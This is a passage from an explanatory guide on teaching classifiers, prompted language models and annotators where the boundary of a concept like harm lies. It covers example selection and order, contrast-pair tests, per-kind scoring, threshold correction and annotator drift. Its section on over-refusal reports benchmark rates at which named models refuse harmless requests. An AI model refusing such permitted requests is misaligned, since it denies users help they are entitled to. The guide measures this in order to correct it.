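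A developer must also choose where to put the block of examples. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in a fixed order and moved them together, testing ten models on eight tasks. On average, the best place was the very start of the system prompt, before the instructions. Answers were least stable when the examples came after the question. For one small model sorting news stories, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the answers. But Llama 3 70B did far better on school maths problems when the examples came after the question, so the start is a sensible default to test against other positions.

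### Changing the examples themselves

The choice of examples can matter much more than their order. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) showed a small model, Gemma 3 4B, eight rated images and then had it rate others. They trained a separate program to select the eight, and it learned to pick a varied set. The table shows the average error, so lower is better.

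| What the model estimated | No examples | Random | Most similar | Program's choice | Program's choice, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's age, in years | 6.10 | 14.86 | 7.61 | 7.05 | 6.51 |
| Beauty of a photograph | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Attractiveness of a face | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Technical quality, ordinary photographs | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
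| Technical quality, artificially distorted images | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Shuffling the program's examples reduced the error on two tasks, raised it on two and made no difference on the fifth. But for age, random examples produced about twice the error of the chosen ones. On two of the tasks, the model did best with no examples.

Similar examples worked best for beauty and attractiveness, which depend on people's tastes, while the varied set did better on the three more factual tasks. Similar examples might also suit judgements of harm, which depend on people's standards, though image ratings are a distant comparison. In the Bluesky moderation test described earlier, models flagged too many posts when they were shown similar violations without similar harmless posts, so software that retrieves similar cases for each new post should retrieve some with each label.

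How much an example helps also depends on the others in the prompt. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) predicted a prompt's performance with about half the error when they allowed for interactions between examples instead of giving each a fixed score. So it makes sense to compare whole sets, not just collect the examples that look best individually.

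### Correct examples that do damage

Examples can make a model worse at cases it would handle well without them. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 32 correctly labelled sentences and asked whether new sentences were positive or negative. A plain example was "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive. Its negated version began "I can't say" and was labelled negative.

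The table shows accuracy on new negated sentences for five of the models.

| Model | No examples | 32 plain | 24 plain, 8 negated | 32 negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 62.6% | 77.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 66.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

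With only plain examples, 11 of the 15 models were less accurate on negated sentences than with no examples. This is a new form of the omitted-subgroup problem, because most of these models could already recognise many of the omitted cases without the examples. The models probably gave "wonderful" too much weight because every example containing it was labelled "positive". Similarly, if every harmful message in a prompt is rude and every harmless one is polite, the model may start to treat a polite fraudulent message as harmless.

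Replacing eight of the plain examples with negated ones raised accuracy on negated sentences in 13 of the 15 models. Accuracy on plain sentences fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any model. The two models that got worse on negated sentences were the smallest in their families.

Too many unusual examples can make a model less accurate on ordinary cases. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on plain sentences fell from 96.4% with no examples to 56.9% with 32 negated examples. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell only to 85.6%, so general confusion doesn't explain most of the drop. The largest recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, stayed above 99% even with all 32 examples negated.

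Qiu and colleagues also varied the position of the negated examples and tested the models on plain sentences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% with 24 negated examples at the start and 97.1% with them at the end. Llama-2-7B did slightly better with them at the start, scoring 81.1% compared with 77.5% at the end. In models with 13 billion parameters or more, the scores for the two placements never differed by much more than one point.

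### The concept the model already has

A model that has read a large part of the internet already has a detailed concept of harm, and the word "harmful" in a prompt brings it into play. Gao and Gao measured this kind of influence with easier concepts, such as animals and food. They wrote each prompt twice, once with the right words as labels and once with the words swapped, so that sentences about animals had the label "food". In the swapped version, the right answer is the one that follows the examples. The two margins then separate the influence of the examples from that of the words' ordinary meaning:

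influence of the examples = (ordinary margin + swapped margin) / 2

influence of the meaning = (ordinary margin − swapped margin) / 2

| Model | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Influence of the examples | Influence of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

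When twelve examples contradicted the words' meaning, the examples outweighed the meaning in the 4B model by a margin of only 0.35, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Larger models in this family followed the examples more. In the version of the 4B model trained to follow instructions, the examples and the meaning each had about two and a half times as strong an influence, so they still nearly cancelled out.

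Teachers are more likely to want to move the boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" than to swap the two words. The ordinary word helps when the teacher's concept agrees with the model's, since the 4B model's margin was only about 1.6 with invented labels. When the concepts disagree, the examples have to override the meaning the model already gives the word. The teacher could instead use a neutral label such as "category A" and define it, but the model would then lose some of the useful knowledge it associates with the ordinary word. These experiments did not test neutral labels on a value concept, so a developer would need to compare both versions.

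Asking a model what it has learned isn't enough. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of artificial concepts, each defined by up to four of seven or eight features. The researchers had checked that the examples ruled out every other concept of the permitted form. The models labelled new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy, but the definitions they wrote were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models typically listed almost every feature as relevant.

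Giving the models both the relevant features and their permitted values usually corrected their definitions, partly because it supplied most of the answer. Liu and colleagues then added one wrong value for each relevant feature. For concepts that required any one of several conditions, Mistral-Small-24B's share of correct definitions fell from 100% to 16%, even though the examples contradicted the wrong values. The models may have relied on the values stated in the prompt rather than the examples. In a prompt about harm, a careless phrase in the definition could also override a good set of examples.

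### Whether a prompted model anchors as people do

In the number experiment described earlier, people kept to their first idea even when later examples pointed to a different one. The prompt experiments don't consistently show a stronger influence from early examples. In the circuit study, shuffling the examples had no effect on average, and the underlying bias favoured late ones. Early examples had more influence in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Llama-2-7B. The mechanism also differs. People who have settled on an idea interpret later examples in light of it, whereas the models that Gao and Gao studied look up all the examples when they reach the new case, without forming an early guess.

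In a prompt, the closest parallel to anchoring is the effect of the whole set of examples. Thirty-two plain sentences made many models worse at a distinction they could already make, whichever sentence came first. Most of the models improved once the set included some of the missing cases, unlike the people who dismissed a late exception.

The models in the sentence-labelling tests answered immediately, so this conclusion may not hold for a model that writes out its reasoning first. Such a model could commit to an idea early, and in the grid puzzles described earlier, reasoning models did adopt partial rules much as people do. Long conversations are another risk, because a model's earlier answers stay in the prompt and may act as further examples. Labelling each case in a fresh prompt avoids this.

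The model already has a centre for a concept like harm, so the first example in a prompt probably doesn't establish it. Examples are most useful where the teacher's boundary differs from the model's.

### A procedure for prompt examples

1. Write the definition and collect a few dozen labelled test cases covering every kind of harm, including cases near the boundary. Keep them out of the prompt. Have the model label them with the definition alone, and record its accuracy for each kind.

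2. Choose examples mainly from the kinds that the model gets wrong, with at least two of each. Add a few clear cases of the other kinds so that the set doesn't suggest that only the difficult ones count.

3. Balance the labels, both overall and within each kind where possible. If the harmful examples include two frauds, include two honest deals that use similar words.

4. Write every example in the same format, as a complete case followed by its label. Avoid bare denials such as "this is not fraud". In a test by Kim with Llama-2-7B, replacing one of four examples with a sentence like "Tim does NOT play basketball" cut the probability of the right answer from 0.85 to 0.23. A contrast case is different, because it shows a whole case and gives it a label of its own.

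5. Build three or four different sets this way and compare them on the test cases. Reject any set that makes the model clearly worse at some kind of case than it was with the definition alone, even if overall accuracy rises.

6. Shuffle the best set and test it in several orders. With eight examples, moving the top one to the bottom seven times gives eight orders, in which every example occupies every position once. Because this keeps most neighbours together, add a few random orders too. Also compare orders that keep each contrast case next to its partner with orders that separate them, since none of these studies tested whether that helps a model.

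7. If accuracy is about the same in every order, pick one order and keep it, so that later changes in the results have fewer possible causes. If individual cases change labels, run those cases in several orders and take the most common answer, or send them to a person.

8. Put the block at the start of the system prompt, then try it just before the new case. Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, because the best position and order for one model may not suit the next.

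## Testing where the boundary fell and correcting it

The teacher needs new cases to find out where a classifier, a prompted language model or a team of annotators has drawn the boundary. Whoever is responsible for the concept must decide the labels for these cases before testing begins. The teacher can then use the cases in four tests, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

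### Scoring each kind of case

Overall scores can hide a missing kind of case, as F1 did in the hate-speech experiment, so the first test is to score each kind separately. One kind scoring far below the rest counts as a failure. Language models' results also vary widely between kinds. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse harmless requests close to the boundary, found an average refusal rate of 16.3% for questions about hate and discrimination and 2.5% for questions about unethical behaviour.

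Separate scores need enough cases of each kind. If a classifier gets a share p of n cases right, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for its true accuracy:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 400 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

A classifier that scores 80% on 50 cases could have a true error rate anywhere from a ninth to a third. A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence, since a classifier with an error rate of 14% would still get 20 out of 20 about once in 20 tries. These estimates assume that the cases are a random sample of their kind, so if all 50 are variations on one story about a house sale, the real uncertainty is greater.

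Annotators can also learn from the test itself. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* (Palmeri and Mack, 2015) describes an experiment in which people were told they had been shown dot patterns too briefly to notice, when they had been shown none. They still distinguished members of the category from other patterns as accurately as people who had studied real examples, because the members in the test resembled one another. If every "no consent" case in a consent test mentioned a threat, annotators could likewise learn during the test to identify those cases by the threat.

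### Testing with pairs

For the second test, the teacher writes new cases and a contrast case for each. A classifier passes a pair only if it labels both cases correctly. One that ignores deception gives the honest seller and the lying seller the same label, so it gets half of the individual cases right but passes none of the pairs. Accuracy on individual cases is a poor guide to the pair score, since a classifier that correctly labels 80% of the honest cases and 80% of the dishonest ones could pass anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs.

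A few pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the people's names. Here the failure is a label that changes.

Natural language processing researchers call such groups of altered cases contrast sets. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to items from ten existing tests, usually reversing the right answer. Models that had done well on the original items did noticeably worse on the altered ones.

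In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which applies a similar idea to over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs safe prompts containing an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The over-refusal score uses only the safe prompts, so a model that refused nothing would get a perfect score.

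Newer tests guard against this by measuring both whether a model refuses what it should and whether it answers what it should. *Safety for Whom?* gives separate refusal rates for 1,539 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,539 that it should answer. *RefusalBench* (2026), which concerns biology research, adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Each model is given each prompt five times, so it can comply at most three times in 75 and still meet that threshold. Fifteen prompts are enough to catch a model that has stopped refusing, but too few to show much about any one kind of harm.

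### Recent results on over-refusal

Current models rarely fail XSTest, but they do much worse on some newer tests. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from public tests for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The table shows how often the models wrote a refusal to prompts the tests' makers labelled harmless.

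| Test | Prompts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% (three models) | 2.8% (GPT-5 mini) |
| PHTest, harmless part | 2,027 | 1.5% (Opus 5) | 5.7% (Haiku 4.5) |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% (Opus 5) | 32.8% (Haiku 4.5) |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 45.2% (Haiku 4.5) |

On XSTest, the best and worst models differ by only six prompts. Developers have had that test for three years, so the low over-refusal rates may partly reflect training on similar prompts. *SSP-Bench* found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between models' results on XSTest and on its own newer over-refusal test, so a good XSTest score doesn't guarantee that a model's boundary is well placed on other prompts.

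PHTest also labels some of its prompts controversial, and these are closer to boundary cases. Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of them and Opus 5 refused 3.0%. We can't call either rate right or wrong until someone decides how the models should respond to such prompts.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how often three models with downloadable weights refused 100,000 real user prompts. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the ideal rate isn't zero. Beam was less likely to answer harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but such requests are uncommon, so this barely affects its overall rate.

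The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A search for typical refusal phrases gave an estimated rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini across all the prompts in Jordan's collection, including harmful ones. The estimate was 20.9% when two other models assessed its full answers, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search found too few refusals. The provider also runs a separate filter, which changing the model's examples would not affect. That filter stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, on top of the 6.2% that the model itself refused.

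A model asked to label messages may refuse to label some of them. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied such refusals in 16 models. A team should count refusals separately, because treating a missing label as "harmless" would hide them.

### Reordering the examples and swapping one

The third test is to retrain or re-prompt the model with the same examples in a different order, then count the test cases whose labels change. Human annotators can't forget the first order, so a team has to show each order to a new group and compare the groups' labels.

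Some labels will change even if nothing else does. Jordan took the non-harmful prompts that each model had refused and sent them to that model four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 13.6% of these prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. The team should first run the original order several times to learn how many labels change by chance. It counts as a failure if reordering changes clearly more labels than this, especially if most of the changes affect one kind of case.

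For the last test, the teacher replaces one anchor example and again counts the changes by kind. Two sorts of swap are useful:

- Replacing an example with another of the same kind, such as one signed form with another, should change very little. If spoken agreements change labels, the classifier was relying on some detail of the first form.
- Replacing an example with one of a missing kind should mainly change the labels of that kind. If nothing changes, a single example was not enough.

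The swap test can also suggest how many examples a correction will need, because a learner that averages its examples may need more than a learner that remembers each case.

### Correcting an invented consent classifier

Suppose a consent classifier's training data contains no lies. The team tests the classifier on six kinds of cases, with 50 of each. The team then adds 40 lies to the training data and retrains it. Finally, the team adds 40 honest versions of the same stories and retrains it again. The table shows how many test cases each of the three classifiers gets right.

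| Kind of case | Right label | Original | With lies | With lies and honest versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | consent | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| Spoken yes or nod | consent | 46 | 38 | 45 |
| Unthinking yes | consent | 44 | 37 | 43 |
| Threat | no consent | 47 | 48 | 47 |
| Incapacity | no consent | 45 | 46 | 45 |
| Lie that changed the answer | no consent | 9 | 43 | 40 |
| All 300 cases | | 240 (80%) | 259 (86%) | 269 (90%) |

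The classifier originally scored 80% overall but only 18% on stories involving lies. Adding more of these stories fixed most of that problem but also made the classifier more likely to label informal agreement "no consent", probably because the added stories involved people talking to each other and all had that label. Adding honest versions of these stories removed most of the side effect.

The middle version could be worse in use than the original. If lies make up 2% of real cases and the other five kinds are equally common, accuracy on real cases falls from 91% to 86%, although the test score rose. The last version brings accuracy back to 91% and catches 80% of the lies. Overall accuracy counts a missed lie and a false alarm equally, so someone has to decide how bad one is compared with the other.

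All three versions labelled the same cases, so the team can judge a change by the cases whose results differ. Suppose that, among the spoken agreements, nine became wrong in the second version and one became right. If the retraining had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The drop from 43 to 40 on lies is much weaker evidence. If four cases became wrong and one became right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 38% of the time.

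Each time the team uses the test results to choose new training examples, it fits the classifier a little more closely to the test. It should therefore set aside a second set of cases and not look at them until it has finished correcting the classifier.

### Moving the threshold

A misplaced boundary can sometimes be corrected without adding cases. Most classifiers give each case a score and apply a threshold, such as "harmful if the score is above 5". If harmful cases score higher than harmless ones but the threshold is in the wrong place, moving it will correct the labels without retraining.

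In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three language models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The researchers wanted to know whether the models failed to detect the harm in the rarer languages or detected it and answered anyway.

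A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers, h(x). Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful requests in the common languages, did the same for harmless ones, and took the direction v from the harmless average to the harmful one. A request's harmfulness score is how far it lies in that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The scores were lower in the rarer languages, but they still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time.

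Suppose harmful requests score about 8 in English and harmless ones about 2, with a threshold of 5. If the averages in Khmer are 4 and −2, the English threshold misses most harmful requests. One harmful example at 4.3 and one harmless example at −1.8 would be enough to show that the Khmer threshold should be between those scores.

Aziz and colleagues found much the same in practice. Setting the threshold with one or two examples per class in the new language often improved the classifier's F1 score on new requests. The gains were clearest for Qwen and Llama, where the borrowed threshold could be very inaccurate. With so few examples, keeping the old direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than learning a new direction. For Gemma, examples from one rare language helped almost as much with others, but for Llama they often didn't.

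The improvement depended on the direction already being roughly right. The benchmark only tested whether requests were classified correctly as harmful or harmless, so the result is little evidence about cases on which people disagree. Moving the threshold also can't correct for an omitted kind of case if the classifier scores it like an ordinary harmless one. In the invented consent test, if lies and honest agreements have nearly the same scores, a threshold that rejects the lies will reject honest agreements too.

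*SSP-Bench* found a correlation of 0.84 between how often models refused harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Some models may therefore differ mainly in their threshold for refusing, and a correction that only makes a model stricter will usually lead it to refuse more harmless requests too.

### Restating the rule or starting again

If a prompted model gives the wrong label to a whole kind of case, the easiest correction is to rewrite the rule to name that kind, but the model may keep giving the old label. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave new context to language models that judge whether content is safe, and most of them kept their original labels in a large majority of cases. They changed more labels when the cases used rarer words, which suggests that a model's existing concept is hardest to change on familiar subjects.

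Keeping a label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new context may not change the right answer. A team that rewrites a rule should therefore select cases whose labels the new wording ought to change and check whether the model changes them. If it doesn't, the team can add examples of such cases to the prompt, or fine-tune the model if that isn't enough.

Retraining from scratch makes sense when many of the original labels were wrong, or when the classifier relies on a feature unrelated to the concept. Training a small classifier takes little compute, so the team can train one version from scratch and another from the current model, then compare them on the same test. Annotators can't start over, so the team has to correct what they have already learned.

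### Undoing early learning

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how learners get past a first idea that is too simple. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort drawings of insects into good and bad ones. Six of the eight drawings followed a rule about one feature, such as the wings, and two were exceptions. Each person saw the drawings in one of three orders, but everyone saw each drawing equally often over 240 trials and got feedback after every answer.

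| Order | Learned the rule and the exceptions | Used only the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then more and more exceptions | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| Many exceptions at first, then fewer and fewer | 19.4% | 56.9% |

People who saw the same mixture throughout still tended to learn the simple rule first. They applied it to the exceptions too, so they got only 44% of those right in their first block of trials, which is worse than guessing.

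The orders also differed in what people had seen most recently. In the last block, half of the trials were exceptions in the rule-first order and none were in the exceptions-first order. To check whether this explained the results, Rubruck and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same sequences and then gave them all an identical final block. The rule-first networks kept about two thirds of their advantage on exceptions, and the exceptions-first networks' disadvantage disappeared. Nobody ran this check with people, so many of those in the last row may simply have forgotten the exceptions.

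The second experiment bears more directly on correction, because it gave people something to unlearn. First, 1,027 people sorted a different set of insects, some using one feature and others combining two. Everyone then moved on to the rule and exceptions from the first experiment. After the one-feature training, 41.7% learned the exceptions by the last block when the mixture stayed the same, compared with 78.8% in the rule-first order. After the two-feature training, the shares were 51.4% and 73.4%. The rule-first order helped more when people had already learned to rely on a single feature.

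The networks provide a possible reason. After the one-feature training, their internal representation had collapsed almost to a single dimension, so the other features produced only weak signals and the networks adjusted to them slowly. A growing share of exceptions separated the features again. When the researchers froze the internal representation, so that training could change only the output, the size of the benefit no longer depended on the type of earlier training. This is good evidence about these networks, but the researchers did not measure people's brains.

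Early learning can therefore be undone, but it took a lot of practice. Each insect appeared 30 times with feedback, and more than a fifth of the rule-first group in the first experiment still used only the rule. These results suggest giving annotators who think that harm means injury a practice session that shows the right answer after every case. The session would begin with cases they already label correctly and gradually add frauds until about half the cases are frauds.

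### When the boundary moves later

Annotators who start with the right boundary may not keep it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposed experiments. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved, while the students who saw a steady mixture did not.

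The same thing happened with threatening faces and with dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. They still did so when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. The researchers tried these remedies only with dots. The students who judged whether proposals were ethical heard only that the proposals might vary, so this experiment does not show that a warning would also fail with ethical judgements, though that is plausible.

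Feedback can reverse the shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online, with and without showing people the right answer after each trial. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue became rare. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue and even missed some clearly blue dots.

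Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often and suspect that they have become too strict, while people with feedback notice their mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones. In 100 cases, half of them harmful, the judge makes five mistakes of each type. If only ten are harmful, the judge misses one and raises nine false alarms, and may respond by becoming stricter about what counts as harm.

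A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback trials first did not widen the category afterwards. Experienced judges may be less affected. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners narrowed the category with feedback but showed no shift without it.

Neural networks can drift in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a very small network with correct labels as one category became rare. It came to favour the common category and recognised only 61% of the rare category's examples. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models became more likely to predict harm as harmful sentences became more common in a long text. Their labels may therefore depend on what else is in the prompt, which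 is another reason to judge each message in a separate prompt.

### Judging a case against the one before

People also compare each case with the last few they have seen. Palmeri and Mack give the example of ten objects numbered from smallest to largest, with the first five in category A and the rest in B. Someone who has just learned that object 10 belongs to B can see that object 3 is very different and correctly guess A, without remembering anything else about the categories. This strategy works badly near the boundary, where objects 5 and 6 look alike but belong to different categories.

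An annotator who has just labelled a violent threat as harm may find a rude message mild, but might have found the same message harmful after a series of polite ones. If harm becomes rare, nearly every doubtful message follows a harmless one, which may partly explain why the concept widens. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari later reduced or removed this effect by making the rare category's range wider at the same time. An occasional extreme case may therefore help people keep milder ones in proportion.

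A team can test whether the preceding case affects labels by showing the same borderline message to some annotators after a serious case and to others after a trivial one. If their labels differ, the team should shuffle the queue and give the most borderline cases to several people in different orders.

### How often to show the anchors again

One way to prevent drift would be to add enough known cases to keep the mixture constant. If a share p of the real messages is harmful and the team wants annotators to see a share q, then the added harmful cases must make up this share of everything they see:

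f = (q − p) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.04 and q = 1/3, f is about 0.31, so the team would have to add 176 harmful cases to every 400 real ones, which is too many for most projects. Lowering q to 10% would require only 27, but the dot experiment produced drift at that level.

A smaller number of known cases can still reveal drift and give annotators some feedback. For someone who labels 400 messages a week, a schedule might look like this:

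1. At the start of each session, the annotator labels the fixed anchor examples in a new order and then sees the right labels and the reasons. The set should include one or two extreme cases.

2. About once in every ten messages, at unpredictable points, the annotator gets a check case with a known label. Over the week, 20 of these are just inside the concept and 20 just outside. The right answer follows immediately.

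3. At the end of the week, the team counts the errors on each side. Five or more out of 20 is a reason to test the annotator again. Someone whose normal error rate is 10% would reach five on a given side only 4% of the time, while someone whose rate had risen to 30% would do so 76% of the time.

4. Once a month, the annotator relabels some doubtful messages from the first week, mixed in with new ones. If many more of them now count as harm, the boundary has moved.

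The check cases have to be new to the annotator, who would otherwise remember the answers. The anchors can stay the same because they are meant to teach. Asking for a label before showing the answer is probably important, since Lyu and colleagues found that seeing examples did not reverse the shift, while feedback did.

None of the experiments described here tested a schedule like this. Lyu and colleagues suggested giving experts who read medical images some cases with known answers, with feedback, during their work, or starting them with a block of practice in which the target is common. They noted that nobody yet knew the effects of giving feedback on only some cases. The experiment with shapes gives the practice block some support, but only within a single session. The numbers above are therefore a starting point. A team could compare them with a lighter schedule by randomly assigning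 annotators to each.

The team doesn't have to give reminders to a classifier with fixed weights, but it should repeat the whole test whenever it retrains the model or changes the prompt. If annotators' new labels go into the training data, the classifier will pick up their drift.

Widening a concept is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start to treat jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. If an organisation decides that its annotators' wider idea of harm is the better one, it should change the rule and the anchor labels, then relabel the older cases the change affects.
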